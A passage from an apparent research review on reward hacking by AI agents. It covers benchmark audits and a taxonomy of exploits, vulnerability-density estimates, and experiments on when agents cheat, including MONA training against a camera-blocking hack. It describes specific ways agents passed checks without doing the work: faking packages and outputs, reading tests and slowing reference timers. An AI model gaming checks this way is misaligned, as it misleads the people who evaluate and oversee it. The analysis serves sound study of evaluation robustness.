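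The researchers told AI models to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the job. More than 40,000 trials turned up 395 tasks that might be exploitable, and a more thorough second round with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 confirmed 331 of them. That is 18% of all the tasks examined, and the rate in individual collections ranged from 13% to 24%.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same six people, revised the count to 323 tasks and gives the share as 16% of 1,968. That total includes 108 duplicates because the collections overlap. The share is about 17% of the 1,860 distinct tasks.

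The confirmed tasks yielded 3,632 successful hacks, which Bercovich and colleagues sorted into eleven classes. A hack can belong to more than one class, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class of exploit | What the agent does | Share of hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | Passes the tests with code that does no real work | 62% |
| Output spoofing | Makes up the expected output | 29% |
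| Constraint loophole | Obeys the letter of the instructions but not their purpose | 23% |
| Structural extraction | Reads the tests or the answers | 15% |
| Binary hijacking | Replaces or alters system programs or libraries | 12% |
| Algorithmic simplification | Uses a trivial method that happens to pass | 9% |
| Input tampering | Changes shared data through a side channel | 9% |
| Keyword gaming | Adds unused code to satisfy a text check | 9% |
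| Metric spoofing | Manipulates timers, counters or scores | 6% |
| Security downgrading | Weakens security while reporting compliance | 2% |
| Deceptive rationalization | Presents the exploit as legitimate | 1% |

The most common hacks leave the check running as designed and pass because it tests too little. Hijacking programs, tampering with inputs and spoofing metrics come closer to disabling the check, and together they account for at most 27% of the hacks. The 18% exposure rate is therefore much better evidence of how often people write weak tests than of how often an agent could disable a good one.

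Many exploitable tasks had more than one way around the check. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which the agent has to set up a virtual display that works at three screen resolutions. One hack installs empty software packages with the right names. Another starts a dummy process that looks like the display program. A third replaces the command that lists the available resolutions with a script that prints the three expected ones. Blocking any one of these leaves the other two open, so counting exploitable tasks understates the number of ways around their checks.

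### Exposure depends on who looks

The two audits give very different figures for Terminal-Bench, although both used a version with 89 tasks. BenchJack's exploit passed nearly all of them, while Bercovich and colleagues confirmed exploits for 14. BenchJack could read the scoring code and needed only one flaw in the parts all the tasks share. The agents in *Terminal Wrench* had to guess what the tests would check, and the dataset covers only task-specific exploits. Both figures are right, but each depends on the search method as well as the benchmark.

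Zhong and colleagues describe an exploit in KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast code for graphics processors and scores it by dividing the running time of a reference program by the running time of the agent's code. To raise its score, an agent that could read the scoring code slowed down the reference program by making it do pointless calculations before each timing. The reported speed-up was 93,862-fold. Agents without the scoring code did not find this trick in any of 49 attempts.

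Forty-nine failed attempts to find an exploit are weak evidence that it is very rare. If 6% of blind attempts would find it, all 49 would still miss about 5% of the time. An audit can therefore prove that an environment contains a circumvention plan, but can hardly ever rule one out.

Agents also miss exploits because they don't really look for them. In the second round of *Terminal Wrench*, Claude Opus 4.6 did the task legitimately in 1,027 of its 2,462 runs, although the prompt told it to hack. Those runs don't show whether the tasks could also be passed with an exploit.

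OSWorld shows how a count can rise with further search. The Berkeley team's first attack on it scored 73%. In the BenchJack audit a few weeks later, OSWorld was among the nine benchmarks on which attacks scored above 90%. The benchmark might have changed in the meantime, but better search seems a more likely explanation.

Another way to look for more exploits is to remove the known ones and search again. When the Berkeley researchers had a coding agent patch all ten benchmarks, the original exploits almost entirely stopped working. BenchJack then searched the patched versions, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of them. The other six still had ways around their checks that the first search had not used. The researchers repeated the patching and searching on the four better benchmarks. After three rounds, BenchJack could no longer find an exploit for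 OSWorld or WebArena, a test of using websites. Those two evidently had few exploits that BenchJack could find, though a better searcher might find more.

Researchers who want an exact count can plant the exploits themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two kinds, hidden solutions and readable tests, to Terminal-Bench's tasks and records when an agent uses them. This measures how often agents use the planted exploits, but not how many exploits the tasks contain, because the instruments detect only the planted ones. The researchers chose a release of Terminal-Bench in which the maintainers had revised 28 of the 89 tasks, so that it would contain fewer unknown exploits.

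### Are software flaws sparse or dense?

Security researchers were arguing about a similar question long before AI agents existed. A *vulnerability* is a programming mistake that gives an attacker access to a system. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (May 2014), the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier considered whether the American government should report the vulnerabilities it finds or keep them for its own attacks. He argued that the answer depends on how many vulnerabilities exist.

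If vulnerabilities are sparse, fixing one makes everybody safer. Other governments probably know about the same few, so the fix may take away a weapon they already have, and developers can eventually fix most of the vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones. A fix then rarely affects anyone else's weapons, and an attacker who loses one can soon find another.

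Dan Geer, the chief security officer of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, took up Schneier's question in a speech that August. In the text that Kill Screen reproduces, he says that removing one flaw from six is a noticeable improvement, but removing one from 6,000 has "no detectable value".

If an attacker needs only one flaw and every flaw is equally easy to find, the average search time is inversely proportional to the number of flaws. Fixing one of six flaws makes the search 20% longer, but fixing one of 6,000 makes it less than 0.02% longer. The same calculation applies when a developer patches one exploit in a training environment.

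Geer believed vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the American government to buy them all. He proposed that it pay ten times any competing bid and publish everything it bought. Schneier thought they were plentiful, but still favoured disclosing most of them, because some are much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Two searchers may tend to find the same flaws even if there are thousands.

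Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. In a well-studied program such as OpenSSL or the Chrome browser, vulnerabilities are sparse, and fixing them makes that program safer. But the world has so much code, and it changes so quickly, that the total number of vulnerabilities is still very large.

Geer (2019) quotes a rough estimate from the security company Veracode of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. He also assumes about 40 flaws of all kinds per thousand lines, so only about a quarter of 1% of flaws would be vulnerabilities. At Veracode's rate, a reader would have to read about 10,000 lines to find one vulnerability, but a program with ten million lines would contain about 1,000.

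*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that modern deployed software always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities. That could be true without vulnerabilities being dense, since a program could always have one more and each could take a skilled team a year to find.

### Estimating the total from overlap

Two searchers who work independently can estimate how many flaws neither of them has found. Suppose one finds 60 flaws and the other finds 50, and 3 flaws are on both lists. The first searcher found 3 of the second's 50, or 6%. If that is typical, the first searcher found about 6% of all the flaws, so 60 is 6% of the total and there are about 1,000. If 30 flaws are on both lists, the first searcher found 60% of the second's flaws, and the total is only about 100. In general, if the searchers find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub>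 flaws, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

Biologists count frogs in ponds this way. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked frogs turn up in a second catch. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested applying the method to vulnerabilities by having three or more independent teams attack the same software. He thought it better to calculate a slightly adjusted version of the formula:

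$$N\approx\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1$$

This reduces the estimate of 1,000 to about 777 and hardly changes the estimate of 100. Either way, a small overlap makes the estimate very uncertain. With two shared flaws instead of three, the simple formula gives 1,500, and with four it gives 750.

Geer also described a method that needs only one searcher. If a team removes 78 frogs from a pond on one day and 57 after an equally long hunt a week later, the catch has fallen by 27%. The first hunt must have removed about 27% of the frogs, so the pond originally held about 290. The patch-and-search rounds on AI benchmarks are a rough version of this method. Geer suggested that a steady rate of patches for ordinary software may mean that flaws are too dense for patching to make a difference.

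The overlap method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but Geer points out that vulnerabilities range from trivial to almost impossible to find. This can make the estimate far too low. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and each of two searchers finds half of the easy flaws and 1% of the hard ones. Each finds 59 flaws, and about 25 are on both lists. Because the overlap comes almost entirely from the easy flaws, the method mostly counts those and estimates a total of about 139 flaws instead of 1,000.

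A test of AI vulnerability scanners shows how much harder some real flaws are to find than others. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten inexpensive models could find 95 vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE had already found with AI in eight open-source projects. Each model received the vulnerable files, without any description of the flaw, and had four attempts. A model got credit only if it identified the same code, cause, method of attack and consequence. The best model found 65 of the flaws and the worst found 38.

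If the flaws had been equally easy to find and the models independent, those scores imply that the expected number of flaws found by all ten models would be about 0.2, and the expected number missed by all ten would be about 0.03. When the models also had a generated briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. An overlap estimate from these models would be too low for much the same reason as in the invented example. The 11 missed flaws are known only because AISLE's own system had found them first.

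### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Before AI search became common, two studies measured rediscovery directly and got quite different results. In one, Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities. According to their abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), independent parties found 15% to 20% of them at least twice within a year. For Android phones, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

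Lillian Ablon and Timothy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 *zero-days*, vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker. They estimated, according to CyberScoop, a 5.7% chance each year that someone else would find and disclose a given zero-day. In their slides, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) add that these zero-days and their exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, and warn that the rediscovery rate depends heavily on the time interval. At a constant 5.7% a year, the chance of rediscovery over 6.9 years is about a third.

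If every flaw were equally easy to find, the rediscovery rate would equal the share of all flaws that other people find in a year. A rate of 20% would mean there are five flaws for each one that others find in a year, and a rate of 5.7% would mean about seventeen. But the two studies probably sampled different kinds of flaw. People who sell or stockpile zero-days have reason to prefer flaws that nobody else will find, while a public record contains whatever people reported. Both rates are also minimums, because intelligence agencies and criminals don't announce what they rediscover.

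The evidence from 2026 is more anecdotal. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), an email discussion among people who work on open-source security, Douglas Bagnall (2026) estimates that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, describes independent groups that use language models reporting the same flaw during its embargo, when it is kept secret so that developers can prepare a fix. Another contributor doubts that duplicates are common, having sent a dozen or so reports to one large project without being told that any was a duplicate. If a third of reports to every project were duplicates, the chance of sending twelve without a duplicate would be less than 1%. Duplicate rates may differ between projects, or the maintainers may not have checked all the reports yet.

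A high rate of duplicates doesn't necessarily mean that few flaws are left. One participant argues that people who ask a language model similar questions will get similar answers. If so, their searches are not independent, and they could keep finding the same flaws while thousands of others remain. The experiment by Simecek and colleagues gives this only partial support. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it did so in only some of its four identical attempts, so even a single model's results are fairly unpredictable. One attempt by each of four leading models found 68 flaws on average, slightly more than the 65 from four attempts by the best model, so the flaws that different models miss overlap but are not the same.

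Some flaws are hard to rediscover even when the searcher is told where to look. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models 18 attempts each at six bugs associated with Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once and Kimi K2 never. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so these rates apply only to models from early 2026.

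### The surge of 2026

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft attributes the volume to language models.

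Software did not become twice as flawed in a year, or at least these figures don't show that it did. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) sets out a simple model of what such counts measure. Let *U* be the number of undiscovered flaws. In a slightly simplified notation, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dU}{dt}=\eta-k\lambda U-\chi$$

New code adds flaws at the rate η. Searchers without AI find a share λ of the undiscovered flaws each year, and AI multiplies this share by *k*. Another χ flaws a year disappear before anyone finds them, for instance when developers replace old code. If *U* is the number of undiscovered flaws, searchers find *kλU* flaws a year. A rise in discoveries could therefore come from more search effort or from more undiscovered flaws.

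For example, suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, new code adds 100 a year, and searchers find 100 a year. Assume for simplicity that no flaws disappear unnoticed. If AI then makes searchers five times as effective, they find about 415 flaws in the first year and 291 in the second. The number of undiscovered flaws falls by about half in those two years, though someone who saw only the discoveries might think the program had suddenly got worse. In the long run, discoveries return to 100 a year, with about 200 flaws still undiscovered.

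The example also undermines Geer's suggestion about patches. A steady rate of patching could mean that flaws are too dense to run out, but it could also mean that developers add new ones as fast as searchers find them. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a blog post from a company that sells vulnerability testing, describes the general problem as "the discovery rate sets the perceived density."

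The total also depends on what counts as a flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws in important software, had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Some of the other findings may be waiting for a fix, and some may be duplicates or not vulnerabilities.

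According to Clubic, the share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. CyberScoop notes that this matches the rate for all vulnerabilities in the same period.

The low share of flaws that are exploited measures what attackers use, so it is weak evidence that the other 98% or so would be hard to exploit. An attacker with one reliable way into a popular product has little reason to develop a second. If the total number of flaws doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. But discovering a flaw is not enough to make attackers use it, since they also need a target that runs the software and has something worth taking.

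Heavily tested projects are the best place to look for signs that flaws can run out. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) describes a program that developers and outside teams, including Google's, had audited for over two decades. They had also used millions of hours of computer time feeding it unusual inputs to make it fail. Veracode's average rate would predict dozens of flaws in a program of several hundred thousand lines, so twelve is few, but all that testing had not led anyone to report them. A commenter on the post asks how anyone knows that Google's researchers had not already found them, and only the absence of public reports is certain.

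AISLE's public list shows a similar pattern. By July 2026 it contained 287 vulnerabilities in 78 projects, an average of fewer than four per project, though it leaves out projects where AISLE found nothing. Vulnerabilities in the most heavily tested projects also seem harder to find. In the experiment by Simecek and colleagues, the typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript applications but only 31% of those in four long-established C projects, including OpenSSL. The C flaws might be harder to find because of the language, or because years of testing had already removed the easy ones. If testing is the reason, the flaws that remain in such projects are both sparse and hard to find.

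### A flaw is usually one step in a plan

A single plan for getting around safeguards may need several vulnerabilities, so the number of vulnerabilities is not the number of plans. A flaw in a web browser might let an attacker run code on someone's computer, but the code may be confined to a sandbox. To reach a protected file, the attacker may need a second flaw to leave the sandbox and a third to gain administrator privileges. In his 2014 essay, Schneier notes that Stuxnet, a cyberweapon built by the United States and Israel, used four zero-days. The Berkeley researchers observe something similar in benchmarks, where giving an agent unnecessary Internet access may do no harm by itself but can combine with another flaw to form a working exploit.

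Because flaws combine, the number of plans can be much larger than the number of flaws. If an attacker has to get through a browser, a sandbox and an operating system, and each has ten suitable flaws, those 30 flaws make 1,000 possible chains. Fixing one flaw still leaves 900. But if the sandbox has only one flaw, there are 100 chains, and fixing that flaw removes them all. Two systems with similar numbers of flaws can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to get around, and a total of 100,000 recorded flaws is a poor measure of that difficulty.

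Most recorded flaws are also irrelevant to any particular agent. An agent in a sandbox with no network connection can't use a mistake in a home router's software. But many circumvention plans need no recorded flaw. An agent might find a password in a settings file, much as the intruder found the keypad code on a sticky note, even though every program involved was working as its developers intended.

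Benchmark audits avoid most of these problems because the exploits they find are usually whole plans that an agent could carry out from its starting point. The nine-line file on SWE-bench Verified takes an agent from an unsolved task to a passing score without needing any other flaw. A comparable audit of a company's network would have to start from one agent's tools and permissions and count the complete chains of steps that get past a particular safeguard, but public records contain only some of those steps.

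## Do agents stop taking such a plan when it gets longer?

Whether an agent takes a circumvention plan may depend less on the plan's length than on how that compares with the length of the honest plan (the *relative-length hypothesis*). Similarly, people will often climb a fence if the nearest gate is a kilometre away, but few bother to climb the same fence if the gate is ten metres away. The hypothesis holds for a planner that picks actions at random, because the odds formula given earlier depends on the difference between the two lengths. It needs testing for agents based on language models, which don't pick actions at random.

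An experimenter can test whether relative length matters by lengthening each plan separately, then both together. If it does, agents should use a circumvention plan less when only that plan gets longer, and more when only the honest plan gets longer. Use should stay roughly constant when both get longer together. If only the circumvention plan's absolute length mattered, lengthening the honest plan would make no difference.

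### Hiding the answer deeper

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* contains the most direct test of a longer circumvention plan. It uses TextArena, a collection of text games, and gives the agent a simulated file system to browse while it plays. In one experiment, the agent played Wordle, in which a player has limited guesses at a secret five-letter word. One of the files contained the answer. The researchers hid it at six levels of difficulty and ran each of five models 30 times at each level.

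| Level | Where the answer was |
|---|---|
| 0 | In the agent's home folder, with its location given in the prompt |
| 1 | In the home folder, among decoy files |
| 2 | One folder down |
| 3 | Two folders down, with decoys in every folder |
| 4 | In a denser file system, with more decoy files and folders |
| 5 | As dense as level 4, but encrypted, with the key in a separate folder |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro read the file less often as it became harder to reach. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read it in every run at level 0 and in none at any higher level.

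Extra effort is a poor explanation for that collapse. At level 1 an agent needs only one more command than at level 0, to list the contents of the folder it is already in, and the prompt included the rule that such commands did not count as turns in the game. The more important change is that the prompt no longer mentioned the file. Most likely these two models didn't look for it. They may also have taken the mention at level 0 as permission to read it, in which case doing so was hardly cheating.

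Qwen and Kimi were able to find such files. In a wider set of games with the answer at level 2, Qwen read a hidden solution in 12% of runs and Kimi in 1.8%. A true rate of nearly 10% could also produce no uses in 30 runs.

When a plan is longer, an agent may decide against it or never think of it. This experiment seems to show mostly the second effect. Researchers could separate the two by counting how often an agent that has seen the file's name then opens it.

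In the ten-game Wordle experiment described earlier, models that had cheated once almost always cheated again. The researchers call hacking "addictive", but plan length may also be part of the reason. An agent that remembers where it found the answer doesn't have to search for it again, so a plan that took several commands in one game takes only one or two in the next.

Kunvar Thaman tried four changes to make cheating harder in the more realistic, office-like jobs of *Reward Hacking Benchmark*: keeping files the task doesn't require out of the agent's reach, varying file names or adding codes that have to carry through from step to step, verifying intermediate results, and running a stricter grader outside the sandbox. Together they cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Agents still completed about as many tasks (82.8%, compared with 83.2% before).

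Each change also helped by itself, leaving rates between 3.8% and 5.2%. Yudkowsky worries that an agent will switch to the nearest plan that nobody has blocked. If these agents had always done so, blocking one kind of exploit would have barely changed the total. Combining all four changes would have left a rate of about 1.3% if their effects had been independent, which is not far from the 0.8% that Thaman observed.

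However, hardening often removes an exploit instead of lengthening it. In the run where o3 copied the answers from a file in the task folder, the hardened version didn't have that file, and the agent did the job honestly. The fall from 6.5% to 0.8% is therefore good evidence that agents cheat less when fewer exploits are available, but weaker evidence about how they respond to longer exploits.

### Making the honest plan longer

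In that o3 run, copying the answers took two tool calls (commands or short programs that the agent runs), whereas extracting the right entries from the 50-megabyte log takes about eight.

Thaman also wrote a hard variant of every task. The hard variants have two to ten times as much data, more decoys, tighter time and memory limits, and extra hidden checks. The exploits are the same in both variants. The median successful honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones.

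| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

The rate went up for all 13 models. If each rate were equally likely to go up or down, all 13 would go up about once in 8,000 attempts. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be convincing on its own, since the confidence interval around its 0% rate extends to 1.3%.

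The direction of the effect fits the relative-length hypothesis, but the effect is much smaller than the odds formula gives for a random planner. On the ten-button panel, each extra honest step multiplied the odds of circumvention by ten. Here, eleven extra calls roughly doubled the odds, a factor of about 1.07 per call. A planner with about a 93% chance of getting each honest step right would behave this way. These agents know how to do the work, so making it longer gives them only slightly more reason to look for a way around the safeguards.

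Thaman goes further, concluding that training suppresses reward hacking in models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 only below some threshold of complexity. Two levels of difficulty can't establish a threshold, and the figures fit a gradual rise in reward hacking just as well.

The hard variants are not only longer but also give the agent less time and memory. This makes it more likely to fail if it works honestly, and it may be responding to that risk rather than to the length. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* helps separate the effects of length and difficulty. It made three of its games harder in five stages, ran each of the five models ten times at each stage, and found that cheating generally increased with difficulty.

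In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers planted a bug that let the agent ignore the rule about larger disks and finish in only 2*n* − 1 moves. When they went from three disks to seven, the shortest honest solution grew from 7 moves to 127, while the exploit grew from 5 to 13. The honest solution was then almost ten times as long as the exploit, and cheating increased, as the hypothesis predicts.

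In Wordle, the researchers increased the difficulty by cutting the number of guesses from six to two. This makes the honest plan much more likely to fail without making it longer. If agents cheat more here too, the chance of failure must affect their choice as well as the amount of work. One model, given only two guesses, began by reading the game's source code. It found that the program filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word, and it set out to exploit this.

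*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found something similar when it ran eight models on twenty coding tasks, three times each. More of the models tended to cheat on the tasks whose scores varied most from run to run. That variation is a sign that the tasks were at the limit of what the models could do. The two tasks on which no model tried to cheat were among those whose scores varied least.

An agent also doesn't have to choose between the two plans at the start. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 runs, of which 314 contained reward hacking, and found that agents did legitimate work before they turned to an exploit. It may therefore make more sense to compare the exploit with the honest work that remains. An agent has little to gain from a two-call exploit when it is one command from finishing, but it may have much more to gain when its third attempt has just failed.

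### Longer chains of tasks

Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps, where each step needs the genuine output of the previous one. Exploit rates were low for one or two steps and rose moderately up to four. They jumped to an average of 8.1% at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven.

Longer chains give an agent more steps at which to cheat, so the share of chains with cheating would rise even if the chance of cheating at each step stayed the same. An agent with a 1.7% chance of cheating at each step would cheat at least once in about 3% of two-step chains, 8% of five-step chains and 11% of seven-step chains. That rise would be smooth, though, without a jump at five steps.

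Thaman attributes the jump to how the fifth step is graded, not to length. In all four families of tasks, an agent can check its own work on the first four steps, for instance by counting records or testing whether a file has the right format. The fifth step is the first that the grader judges against something the agent can't see, such as held-back data. An agent that can't tell whether its honest work is good enough has less reason to trust it. If this explanation is right, moving the hidden check to step three should move the jump there too.

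The jump rests on very few cases. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, because a single run could cost up to $50, so one more exploit would raise a model's rate by 20 percentage points. The 13 models attempted 65 five-step chains in total, and a rate of 8.1% means that about five of those contained an exploit. That is enough to suggest an explanation, but not to choose between this one and others.

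### When no honest plan works

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) covers the extreme case, in which no honest plan can succeed. It uses coding tasks from two existing benchmarks, with the tests altered so that no correct program can pass. One version changes a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, and another adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions told agents to follow the written specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

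No honest plan can succeed on these tasks, so agents would nearly always cheat if only the relative length of plans mattered. GPT-5 came fairly close on repairs to real software, where it cheated on 76% of tasks with one altered answer and 54% of tasks with contradictory tests. But it cheated on only 2.9% of short algorithmic problems with one altered answer.

The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. On the contradictory version of the algorithmic problems, looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate from 1% to as much as 92%, even though the tests and the ways around them stayed the same.

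Zhong and colleagues then gave agents a quick, honest way to end the run. An agent that found an error in the task could submit a fixed phrase asking for human help. On the software repairs with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Submitting the phrase doesn't pass the tests, so it is not an honest plan for reaching the original goal. But many of these agents seem to have cheated partly because they had no other quick way to finish.

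Agents cheated more often on the impossible version of a software task if the task had been easier before the researchers altered it. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent has to understand the code before it can cheat, and that this takes longer in a complicated task. If so, the harder tasks have longer circumvention plans. None of the tasks has an honest plan, so only the length of the circumvention plan varies. Agents then used the plan less when it was longer, as the hypothesis predicts, although the result can look like evidence against it.

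*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares tasks with and without a workable honest plan in the same environment. It uses 154 difficult programming problems and lets agents read and edit the test files. In nine problems, which the paper calls ambiguous, the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. An agent that solves one of these properly may still fail, and some are nearly impossible to pass without cheating. The table shows how often each agent wrote the expected answers into its program instead of computing them.

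| Agent | 145 clear problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22% |

This exploit takes the same few steps in both kinds of problem, so the difference must come from the honest plan. The right-hand column covers only four, three and two problems, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

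On the algorithmic problems in *ImpossibleBench*, with similar tools, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. Gabor and colleagues suggest their own rates are higher because models are more willing to write in an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong. That may be part of the reason, but *ImpossibleBench* also used instructions its creators had refined to discourage cheating, and those alone could explain the gap.

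More recent models still cheat when no honest approach works, but less often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, and 20% of the time when instructed not to hack. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's screen, the same kind of instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24% to 31.6%. Even without the instruction, all four rates were below half, so these models usually accept failure when the only alternative is to cheat.

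### Training an agent to look fewer steps ahead

The experiments so far varied the plans but not the agent. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, changed how far ahead training teaches an agent to plan. Its method is meant for reward hacks that need at least two steps, where no step helps the agent without the others.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward plus everything that follows. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward at step *i*, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of

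$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots$$

An action that earns nothing now but sets up a successful cheat ten steps later therefore gets credit for it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts off everything after the current step and adds a second term:

$$r^{I}_i+r^{A}_i$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer. Covering a camera would earn no immediate reward and little approval, so training would not reinforce it.

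The test used a small simulated world based on an older example by Stuart Armstrong. An agent on a four-by-four grid can push two blocks, and gets one point for each block it pushes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it detects a block going in, because the designers want only one block in the hole. But the agent can push one block in front of the camera, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the first block too.

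The agent loses 0.01 points per step, so it could take up to 100 extra steps to get the second block without lowering its score. The game lasts at most 50 steps, so an agent that plans the whole game would still gain from a longer cheat if it had time to finish it. Such an agent does learn to block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues then varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards the agent takes into account. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single block, as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more and more starting positions. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but even with large errors it performed well without cheating over a range of horizons. Without any approval, an agent with a very short horizon couldn't complete the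 task.

Another version of the experiment used four semi-transparent blocks and varied the length of the cheat by requiring one, two or three of them to obscure the camera. When the agent needed more blocks, it started to cheat only at longer horizons. Larger grids lengthened both the honest plan and the cheat, and the agent needed a longer horizon for either, but the pattern stayed the same. The larger-grid test is one of the few experiments that lengthen both plans together, and its result roughly matches the relative-length hypothesis.

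A simplified case shows why. Suppose an agent gets no approval and has to plan *h* steps ahead to complete the honest plan and *c* steps ahead to complete the cheat. A horizon of *M* steps lets it do the job without cheating only if

$$h\le M<c$$

If the honest plan takes 10 steps and the cheat takes 25, any horizon from 10 to 24 steps allows the honest plan and rules out the cheat. No horizon does both when the honest plan takes eight steps and the cheat takes two, as in the log task. Approval helps because it rewards honest progress at every step, which in effect reduces *h* to one. But Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method does nothing about a cheat that fits into a single step. Designers have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

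MONA also works on an agent that already knows the cheat. Another test started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it takes to teach a new agent the intended behaviour. The training must have worked by making the plan unrewarding, since the agent had already discovered it.

An agent trained with MONA will almost always get less measured reward than one trained normally, because it isn't trying to maximise the total. It also can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. The paper gives the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and MONA would probably never have taught AlphaGo to play it.

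However, a model that earns less measured reward can still do the task better. In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, it was repeating one trivial test ten times and writing a program that passed only that test. The version trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward but did much better on tests the researchers had held back.

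The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks people could still usually detect and fix. A short horizon also doesn't guarantee safety. An agent may still find the first part of a long cheat if that part happens to earn reward by itself, and then it only has to find the rest.

### The same plan, used at very different rates

An alternative to the relative-length hypothesis is that agents differ mainly in their willingness to cheat. In Thaman's experiment, nearly doubling the length of honest work doubled the average exploit rate. But on the same standard tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 23 times as often as the closely related DeepSeek-V3. Both models cheated more often when the honest work got longer. Willingness and length both matter, but differences in willingness had a much larger effect over the range Thaman tested.

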